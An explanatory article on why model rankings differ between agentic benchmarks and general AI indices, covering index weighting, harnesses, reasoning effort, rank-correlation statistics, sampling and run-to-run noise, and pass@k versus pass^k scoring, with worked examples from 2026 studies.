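# When rankings on agentic benchmarks differ from rankings on general AI benchmarks, and what that means for designing evaluations

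## General indices, agentic benchmarks and what each one ranks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers, buyers and AI companies use benchmarks to rank language models, but the rankings can differ from one benchmark to another. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut or repairing work that another model left behind. For 17 of the models, they also looked up the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest index of the 17, at 57.6, but came fourth on the teamwork tasks with 71.0 points out of 100, behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon (76.6) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (76.5) and GPT-6.1 Sol (74.5). The two measures still agreed closely across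 the whole group, with higher-index models usually scoring higher on teamwork.

The Intelligence Index is a general index, a score that combines many benchmarks and aims to show a model's overall capability. The teamwork test is an agentic benchmark. In such a test a model takes many steps with tools in an environment, and its score depends on the outcome or on how it worked. (About two thirds of the teamwork tasks are conversation without a shared workspace, so it is not a pure case.)

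### One task from instruction to score

The older and simpler kind of benchmark is a question-and-answer test. HLE-Diamond, for example, has 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The model answers each question, and its answer doesn't affect what it is given next. A second language model compares each answer with the official one, and the score is the share of correct answers.

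*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, is an agentic benchmark that gives AI agents research tasks on a small language model, Google's Gemma 2. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits that model's internal activity into 131,072 features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. In one task, the agent must find the feature that best represents Portuguese. It writes short texts and sends up to 64 of them at a time to a probe, which returns the features that respond most strongly. Some of those will respond to English text about the Portuguese language, or to something else, so a careful agent writes further texts to tell the candidates apart. It can repeat this without limit before submitting the number of a single feature.

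The evaluator then runs the chosen feature on texts the agent never saw and measures how prominent the feature is on Portuguese text, how well it separates Portuguese from decoys, and how far turning it up pushes Gemma's own writing towards Portuguese. The task score is the unweighted average of these measures. Across 20 such tasks, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first with 65.8, while expert-curated features scored 85.6. Tan and colleagues found that the agents often designed sensible comparisons but then misread the measurements. A question-and-answer test would not reveal this kind of failure, because it contains no measurements to interpret.

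The ranking on an agentic benchmark can also depend on what its designer counts as doing well. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, then repeated the tasks with information missing, irrelevant material added or false details inserted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the clean tasks, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 on the altered ones. Kimi K3 had the worst clean score, 40.0, but fell only to 39.0. DeepSeek's model therefore ranks first and Kimi K3 last on clean tasks, but they swap places when models are ranked by the share of their score they lost. Twenty-five tasks is a small sample, but a reversal this large reflects the choice of what to score as well as differences between the models.

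### What a name on a leaderboard refers to

A language model only produces output, mostly text, so it needs other software to search a folder or run a program. This software, called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and turns its output into actions. An agentic benchmark always measures a system, meaning a model together with its harness, even when the leaderboard names only the model. Xu and colleagues ran all ten of their models in one harness, OpenAI's Codex CLI. Tan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models in Codex and the other eight in a different harness, Cursor, so some of the differences in their ranking could come from the harness.

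The model part of a system sometimes includes more than one model. In June 2026, the top entry on the Intelligence Index was Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback", meaning a second Anthropic model answered some requests.

Rankings also depend heavily on reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers or acts. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that publishes the Intelligence Index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, at about ten times the cost per task. At low effort it would rank just below Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheap model of the same family, at maximum effort (36). In the teamwork comparison, Wu and colleagues ran every model at its lightest setting, whereas the index figures came from each model's highest. This mismatch does not explain why Opus came fourth, because it also came last when they ran the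 four leading models at high effort.

A vendor, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, is an organisation that develops and releases a family of models. Some vendors release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Others keep the weights of their models proprietary and sell access through their own service or a licensed host. Comparisons sometimes list a model as open-weight before its weights are available. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, with 46 points, before Moonshot had released its weights. The best models that people could download at the time scored 32.

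### The Intelligence Index as a weighted average

The Intelligence Index is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with each score converted to a common scale and each benchmark given a fixed weight. A ten-point lead on a test weighted at 5% adds half a point to the index. The same lead on a test weighted at 15% adds 1.5 points, which is more than the one-point gap between the top two models in October 2026.

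Some scores must be converted before they can count toward the index. AA-Briefcase gives a model an office project with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps to produce reports, spreadsheets or slides. Language models then check the results against a list of criteria and compare two competitors' files for quality of analysis and presentation. The result is an Elo rating, like those used in chess. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the index subtracts 500 from that rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test with 1,812, which converts to 0.656 and, at a weight of 15%, adds 9.8 index points.

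The weights reflect the publisher's judgement about which work matters and are not determined by data. The publisher revised that judgement several times in 2026. The table gives the weights in per cent for three versions, with the agentic tests first.

| Benchmark | What the model does | v4.1 (June) | v4.3 (September) | v5 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks that end in files | 20 | 10 | – |
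| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | – | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Conversational agent work for a bank | 14 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business applications | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical work at a command line | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work at a command line | – | – | 15 |
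| **All agentic tests** | | **50** | **40** | **60** |
| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, then HLE-Diamond | Difficult expert questions | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with credit for not inventing answers | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPQA | Science questions | 6 | – | – |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | – |
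| GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | – | 10 | 5 |

So comparing "general" and "agentic" rankings partly means comparing an average with one of its own components. Agentic tests make up 60% of version 5 of the index, or 70% counting CritPt, which models now attempt with a tool for running code. A model that is weak at agentic work in general cannot easily lead this index. If the leader does badly on some agentic benchmark, the cause is more likely to be a weakness in that kind of work, or the way the benchmark measures it, than a broad weakness with tools.

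In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA because the leading models had nearly saturated it. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for vendors to train for them. That weight reached 60% in version 5. Replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0 also changed the harness from Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent.

### Did the order of the leading models change?

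The top-ranked model changed often in 2026, mostly because vendors released new models. Claude Fable 5 led when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, Claude Opus 5 led in August, Claude Fable 5.1 in early September and Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Isolating the effect of a new index version requires comparing the same models across versions.

Some revisions did not change the order of the models. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade the answers, which moved most scores by less than a point. The September versions lowered scores considerably but kept the summer's leaders in the same order. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61, 60 and 59 in the summer, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and 51, 50 and 47 in version 4.3. A reader who compared these scores without checking the version would conclude that all three models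 had become worse.

A smaller change was enough to remove the lead at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2, but version 4.3 replaced two tests with a combined weight of 15%, and the two models tied at 53. Astra scored higher than Fable on both new tests.

Version 5 changed the order more. Wu and colleagues retrieved their index scores on 22 October, five days before version 5 appeared, so their scores can be compared directly with the new ones. Under version 4.3.2, the top six of their 17 models were Claude Opus 5.5 (57.6), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (56.0), Claude Fable 5.1 (53.4), GPT-6 Astra (52.7), Gemini 4 Argon (52.6) and GPT-6.1 Sol (51.8). Under version 5, Opus stayed first with 58, but Astra rose to second with 57 and Sol to third with 55, while Gemini scored 50. The leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points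 to 12.

The choice of index version explains only part of the disagreement between the general and teamwork rankings. Astra and Sol rank fourth and sixth on the older index, so they appear to do better as teammates than their general rank would suggest. On version 5 they rank second and third, the same as in the teamwork ranking. Opus still falls from first in the general ranking to fourth in the teamwork ranking, and Gemini, the best teammate at the default setting, ranks slightly lower on version 5 than on the older index.

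### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a fitted curve

A weighted average works well when one organisation can run every test on every model, but most published scores do not cover every combination. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and found scores for only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Averaging only the available scores could rank a model tested on easy benchmarks above a better model tested on hard ones.

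The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses 41 benchmarks, with scores from Epoch's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. The core is a logistic curve, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out as follows:

$$\text{predicted score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

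Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, which Epoch publishes as the ECI, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 0.5. With an illustrative slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty would score 0.73, and a model twenty points above it would score 0.88. With a slope of 0.3, the model ten points above would already score 0.95, and the benchmark would soon stop distinguishing between strong models.

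Fitting means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the available scores. Missing scores are left out of the calculation, not counted as zeros. If one model has results on benchmarks A and B and another has results on B and C, their results on B place them relative to each other. A and C refine the estimate because other models also have scores on them. Epoch requires at least four benchmarks before it publishes a value for a model. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current procedure, which is Bayesian and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate.

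This index's values also change, though for different reasons. Because the index is fitted jointly, new results for one model can slightly shift the value of another whose own scores have not changed. The method is particularly weak on new benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says that the method probably overestimates their difficulty. A model that scores well on such a test early may therefore get somewhat too much credit.

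The ECI predicts the same ranking of models on every benchmark, because every curve rises with capability and a model with a higher ECI therefore has a higher predicted score on each one. Lin and Lin note the same property in their similar method. The formula cannot represent a model that is better at office work and worse at physics; such a model scores higher than predicted on one test and lower on the other. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 in general is as good at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Researchers have tested how well a single number describes the models.

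### Better overall, or better for this work

People consult a ranking to find out which model is better overall or which is better for a particular kind of work. A general index ranks models overall, and its ranking holds for the mix of tasks its makers chose. The Intelligence Index specifies that mix through explicit weights. In the ECI, the mix depends on which benchmarks are included and how much each one influences the fit.

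For the second question, the average can mislead even when every score in it is accurate. Six models lead at least one of the nine tests in version 5, according to Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 leads three: FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, although it is 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the index. Gemini 4 Argon, which is 8 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, leads AutomationBench-AA with 78%.

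There is good reason to start with Gemini for a company that wants to automate its sales and support workflows, and with Opus for one that wants a single model for work it cannot yet foresee. It would be a mistake to give the first company the overall ranking as evidence about its workflows without checking whether the overall and workflow rankings agree for the models it is considering.

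## Measuring how far two rankings disagree, and whether chance could explain it

To check whether an overall ranking also holds for a particular kind of work, a buyer can match the models and their settings across the two measures, rank the models on each, calculate how closely the rankings agree, and estimate how much they would disagree by chance alone. The last step often changes the conclusion, because leading models tend to have similar scores and many agentic benchmarks have few tasks.

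### Matching models and settings

The comparison can include only models with scores on both measures. Both scores should come from the same version of the model at a similar reasoning effort, which often leaves very few models. For SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues could match only four of their ten agents to an Intelligence Index score at comparable high effort. Kimi K3, which led their benchmark, was not among the four, so the comparison cannot show how it ranks on the Intelligence Index.

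Cost can also make matching harder. In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on predicting events in a strategy game and compared the results with the Intelligence Index. The open-weight models answered questions about all 1,900 points in the recorded games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost more to run, answered questions about only 190 of them, at medium effort. The smaller set has the same mix of games, so it should give about the same scores on average, but these two models' scores are less certain than the other nine. Their index scores would also need to come from medium effort to match.

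The two measures should not share tests. If the general index includes the agentic benchmark, evaluators should recalculate the index without it before comparing the two.

### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, uses pairs of models. *C* is the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders:

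$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both coefficients equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For unrelated rankings they average 0. Spearman's formula squares the differences, so one model that moves a long way counts for more than several that move one place each. Kendall's has a simpler meaning: at τ = 0.6, the two measures agree on the order of 80% of the pairs. (Tied models usually share the average of the places they occupy, and both formulas have versions that allow for this.)

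The comparison by Tan and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. They used version 4.2 of the index.

| Model | Index score | Index rank | Benchmark score | Benchmark rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 1 | 65.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 2 | 62.93 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 3 | 57.28 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 4 | 59.57 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the six pairs of models, five are in the same order on both measures, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

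Chance could explain the coefficient of 0.8, which Tan and colleagues describe as strong agreement, because they compared only four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. One matches the index exactly, and three others differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so four of the 24 give a coefficient of 0.8 or more. If the benchmark were unrelated to the index, the chance of at least this much agreement would be 4 in 24, a one-sided p-value of 0.17. Even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.04. Tan and colleagues also correlated the three parts of the benchmark score with the index and got 1.0 for separating a concept from decoys and 0.4 for each of the other two parts. Nine of the 24 orders give 0.4 or more, so those two values are hardly evidence of agreement.

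With more models, the same small disagreement barely affects the coefficient. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) ranked 24 models on 750 tasks that require outside software services, then ranked them again without the tasks that each model's own family had helped to write. Three pairs of neighbours swapped places, and the coefficient was 0.997. Three swaps among 24 models give a much higher value than one swap among four, so a coefficient means little without the number of models. A value of 0.997 can also hide a change that matters to a reader, such as GLM-5.1's fall from second place to third.

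### The rank gap of a single model

A coefficient describes the whole list. The simplest measure for one model is its rank gap, which is its rank on the agentic benchmark minus its rank on the general index. In the teamwork comparison by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the index and fourth on teamwork, a gap of 3. Gemini 4 Argon ranked fifth on the index and first on teamwork, a gap of −4.

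Rank gaps exaggerate small differences when models have similar scores. The models in third to sixth place on that index were within 1.6 points of each other, so a slightly different set of tests could have moved Gemini by two places. It is best to report the difference in scores alongside the difference in ranks.

The model that ranks first on one benchmark can only keep its rank or fall on another. It probably came first partly because it is good and partly because the particular questions and runs happened to suit it, and that luck will not carry over to another benchmark. We should therefore expect some leaders to fall even if both benchmarks test exactly the same ability.

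The p-value of 0.17 is the probability that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well, so it doesn't show whether chance could explain the disagreement. Testing that requires estimating how often chance would produce a difference this large if both measures truly put the models in the same order.

### Error from having few tasks

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks it could have contained. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *M* independent tasks, with one run on each, the standard error of its score is

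$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 14 points in each direction. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points. Kamiński and colleagues used 750 tasks and report intervals of about 3.6 points in each direction for their best models.

These formulas rely on an approximation that works well for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, the approximation makes scores look more certain than they are. Other methods, such as the Wilson interval, suit small benchmarks better.

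The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score. If each model ran on a separate set of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. A model that is truly 5 points better would then score lower about 31% of the time.

Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error, because a batch of unusually hard tasks lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. Suppose that model A solves 28 of 50 tasks and model B solves 22. They both solve 20 and both fail 20, which leaves eight that only A solves and two that only B solves. The standard error depends on those last ten tasks:

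$$SE_{A-B}=\frac{1}{50}\sqrt{8+2-\frac{(8-2)^2}{50}}\approx 0.061$$

A's 12-point lead has a standard error of 6.1 points if we compare the two models task by task, and 9.9 points if we treat their scores as separate experiments. With the smaller error, the lead is about twice its standard error, at the edge of what people usually call statistically significant. Comparing task by task reduces the error more when the models succeed and fail on the same tasks more often, but it requires results for each task, which many leaderboards do not publish.

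### Variation between runs

An agent can also get a different score when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one harness, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

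Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, even though it is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change a word. In an agentic task, one different word can lead to a different command, which returns a different result. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, after which the model followed different strategies.

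A single run of each model can put two similar models in the wrong order. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found this on reasoning tests, where the scores from 30 runs of different models overlapped substantially. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, detecting the benefit of a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each agent, and telling apart similar agents that use the same model would take 39 to 113.

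More runs help only up to a point, because they do not add new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, express the squared standard error of an average score as

$$SE^2=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau_{\text{task}}^2+\frac{w}{N}\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs on each. The first term in the brackets is how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and *w* is the average variation between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

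In their simulated example, an agent makes 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the correct standard error is 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which is far too low. A real case is *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of requests to software services. Its hardest set contains 1,045 runs by 19 models, but the runs come from only eleven simulated environments. GPT-5.5 scored 72.7% and GPT-5.4-mini scored 43.6%, yet their intervals overlap.

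In some settings, repeated runs add very little precision. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), differences between problems accounted for about three quarters of the variation in results on 99 coding problems. At that share, even unlimited runs would cut the standard error by only about 13%. Repeated runs may help more on agentic tasks, where more can change from run to run.

Variation between tasks matters when a claim is about similar work in general, but not when it is only about the tasks tested. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 hotel and travel booking tasks before and after extra training. Its score rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, a gain of 9.3 points, for which they report a standard error of 1.1 points. Their published success rates give the same standard error if one counts only the variation between runs. The model almost certainly improved on these 104 tasks, but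 its gain on other booking tasks is less certain than a standard error of 1.1 points would imply.

The same distinction applies to the one swap in the SAEScientist-Bench comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 based on the variation across their three runs, so another run of the same tasks would probably not reverse the lead. But Sol did better on average on the eight tasks about languages and everyday concepts, while Gemini did better on the twelve about professional topics and reports. A benchmark with more languages might have ranked them in the same order as the index. Sol also used a different harness, which is another possible cause of the swap.

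### Why agent runs vary more than simple sampling predicts

Simple sampling treats each run as a coin toss whose chance of success depends only on the model's ability and the task's difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found more variation than this would produce on a mathematics competition and on Toolathlon, which tests agents that use tools. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can find known security flaws, has the same pattern.

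A model may have the right approach for one task and succeed almost every time, yet fail almost every time on another task that is no harder for models in general. Repeated runs of the same task therefore provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.3, five runs provide about as much information as 2.3 independent ones.

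*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) points out that a few severe failures also add a lot of variation, because the standard deviation squares each run's distance from the mean. Nine runs that score 80 and one that scores 0 have a standard deviation of 25 points.

This extra variation does not necessarily change the ranking. When Buran and Čadek allowed for it, the order of the agents stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995. However, it did change how confident one could be about the order of two particular agents.

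The bootstrap is a practical way to include all this in a comparison. Each round draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, then draws runs within each task in the same way. It rescores every model on the new set and recalculates the ranks, the coefficient and the rank gaps. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of each figure shows its uncertainty. If a model's rank gap is 3 but ranges from −1 to 6 across the rounds, chance could explain it. When several tasks share an environment, as in *APIFlow-Bench*, each round should draw whole environments rather than individual tasks.

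### Unreliable tests lower the correlation

Noise nearly always makes two measures look less similar than they are. The size of this effect depends on their reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models}+\text{variance from noise}}$$

(*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) goes further and splits the variation between the model, the harness and the task.) The psychologist Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank coefficient, showed in 1904 how reliability limits a correlation:

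$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose a general index has a reliability of 0.9 and an agentic benchmark has a reliability of 0.6. If the two measured exactly the same ability, their true correlation would be 1, but the observed correlation would be √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.73. The gap would be due to measurement error, not to agentic work needing a partly different ability.

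The formula also works in reverse. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.60 suggests a true one of about 0.82. This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, and it is exact only for ordinary correlations and approximate for ranks. With few models, it can produce impossible values above 1.

### The range of models changes the result

Reliability is not a fixed property of a benchmark, because it depends on how different the models are. Take the benchmark of 50 tasks, with a standard error of 7 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its reliability is about 0.67. Among leading models with a standard deviation of only 4 points, it falls to about 0.24. Even with an index reliability of 0.9, perfect agreement would then appear as a correlation of about 0.47. (This is somewhat pessimistic, since part of the error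 cancels when all models take the same tasks.)

Including both old and new models in a comparison has the opposite effect. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so the two tests rank that pair the same way whatever they measure. With enough such pairs, the correlation will be high even if their rankings of the newest models disagree completely.

The best-known figures on the subject come from Epoch AI, which in 2026 published the rank correlations between 17 benchmarks (15, according to its description of the method). The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that rank high on one benchmark therefore tend to rank high on others, and this tendency is only modestly stronger within a category.

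Epoch AI warns that the range of models substantially affects these numbers. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while its data for Fiction.liveBench include only models released since December 2024. METR Time Horizons will therefore tend to correlate more strongly with other tests that cover many years, for reasons that have little to do with what it measures.

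Some of the pairs also have few models in common. The minimum was five, and two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. One cell of such a table therefore does not prove that two benchmarks agree, though the median over many pairs is much more stable.

Epoch also correlated each benchmark with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. The median is higher here partly because the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs.

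So the correlation for a handful of leading models could be well below 0.73 even if the benchmarks disagree no more than usual, which makes 0.73 an unsuitable standard for judging them. A fairer standard would be the correlation for the same models on two other benchmarks of similar size.

### One success or success on every run

Two rankings can also differ because they count success differently. When an agent attempts each task several times, there are three common ways to score it. The average success rate, or pass@1, shows how often a single attempt works. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For one task with a success probability *p*:

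$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k\qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=p^k$$

One calculates these for each task and averages them. The result depends on how a model's successes are spread over the tasks. For example, hypothetical model A has a 60% chance of solving each task, while hypothetical model B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | At least one of five | Average run | All five |
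|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 60% | 8% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A is better for a user who can check the results and try again. Model B is better for a company whose agent issues refunds without supervision, as long as the company knows which tasks to give the agent.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts, and it succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. Kimi K3's overall success rate was only 9 points lower, at 57.4%, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on just 17.6% of the tasks.

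In other tests the order itself changes. Srivastava (2026), in *CFAgentBench*, tested three open-weight models on 40 construction-finance tasks with five runs each. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate, at 67% against 54% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen led on the share of tasks completed in all five runs, with 40% against 38%. This is a difference of one task, so Srivastava treats the order as uncertain, but is confident that DeepSeek's score falls sharply when success in all five runs is required, because that comparison uses the same model and tasks.

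*AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete instructions, contains a similar reversal. When the goal was ambiguous, GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in three runs slightly more often than a DeepSeek Flash model (52.6% vs. 51.6%), but the DeepSeek model succeeded in all three runs more often (15.1% vs. 11.5%).

The scoring rule also affects how well a benchmark can separate models. On the full set of tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, the 19 models scored within 7 points of each other when one success in five runs was enough, because nearly all of them could do nearly every task at least once. When all five runs had to succeed, their scores spanned 44 points. If the models were equally good, sampling noise alone would produce a spread of about 7 points on this stricter measure, and somewhat more because some tasks share an environment. Most of the 44-point spread therefore reflects real differences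 in consistency. Ranking the models by their best attempt would give a much less reliable order, which would also correlate less with any other measure.

When tasks have graded scores, the pass mark can also affect the ranking. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts a task as passed at a score of 0.75. The ranking by success on every run changed little when the mark was moved to 0.70 or 0.80, with Kendall correlations to the original ranking of 0.89 and 0.93. At 0.90, the correlation fell to 0.74.

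A model may rank lower on an agentic benchmark only because the benchmark requires it to succeed on every run, while the general index uses average scores. If the results of individual runs are available, one can test this by rescoring the benchmark by average success and checking whether the rank gap remains.

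## Cases where general leaders fall behind on agentic tasks, and cases where they do not

General and agentic rankings disagree far more in some studies than in others. In a test of coding assistants, five of eleven models ranked more than three places away from their general rank. In the teamwork comparison by Wu and colleagues, 87% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings, but the six leading models were in nearly the opposite order. A model can lose places because it did badly or because its rivals did unusually well, so the scores matter as well as the ranks.

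### Coding assistants

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, graded whole working sessions with a coding assistant, from the user's first message to the final state of the code. Most of them work at Explyt, a company that makes such an assistant. Their benchmark has 16 Java programming scenarios, many based on interviews in which programmers described their work from that day or the day before. A language model plays the user. In one scenario, described in Explyt's blog post *AgentLens* (2026), the user wants tests for part of an open-source web application but names the part only when the agent asks. Each scenario runs twice, once with a relaxed user and once with a mildly rude one, which gives 32 sessions per agent.

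Automated checks verify, for example, that the project's tests pass and that the agent has left other files unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then grades each session on the end result, compliance with explicit instructions, avoidable mistakes, tool use, and how pleasant the agent was to work with. The overall score is the unweighted average of these five grades and the pass rate on the automated checks, so the checks make up only one sixth of it.

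In Explyt's own harness, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 81.5 points out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 73.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 70.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 54.5 and Xiaomi's Mimo V2.5 Pro 45.1.

Podivilov and colleagues compared the rankings of eleven of the models on AgentLens and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Mimo ranked 4.9 places lower on AgentLens than on the index (90% interval 3.4 to 6.4), and Gemini ranked 3.8 places lower (2.4 to 5.1). Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked 3.4 to 3.9 places higher, with intervals that exclude zero. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked about the same on both. The gaps are probably fractions because they are averages over bootstrap rounds. Neither Mimo nor Gemini led the index. Judging from the gaps, Gemini was about third or fourth of the eleven on the index and Mimo about sixth.

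Of the eleven evaluations that Artificial Analysis publishes and that were compared with the AgentLens ranking, APEX-Agents-AA had the highest rank correlation, at 0.82, but it had scores for only seven of the models. The correlation was −0.41 with IFBench, which tests following precise instructions, and −0.25 with τ²-Bench Telecom, which tests customer service for a telephone company.

Podivilov and colleagues conclude that the rank gaps separate models trained to do well on tests from models built for sustained work with tools. They suggest that Mimo and Gemini fell because their vendors optimised them for the academic and reasoning tests in the index.

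Their correlations only partly fit this explanation. They list τ²-Bench Telecom as an agentic benchmark, so a ranking based on sustained tool use should agree with it, but its correlation with the AgentLens ranking of coding assistants is negative. That ranking agrees best with APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe as a test of non-coding digital work.

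With so few models, chance could produce much of this pattern. Two unrelated rankings of eleven models would have a correlation of −0.41 or lower about 10% of the time, and two unrelated rankings of seven models would have a correlation of 0.82 or higher about 2% of the time. These were also two of eleven correlations, and 0.82 was the highest.

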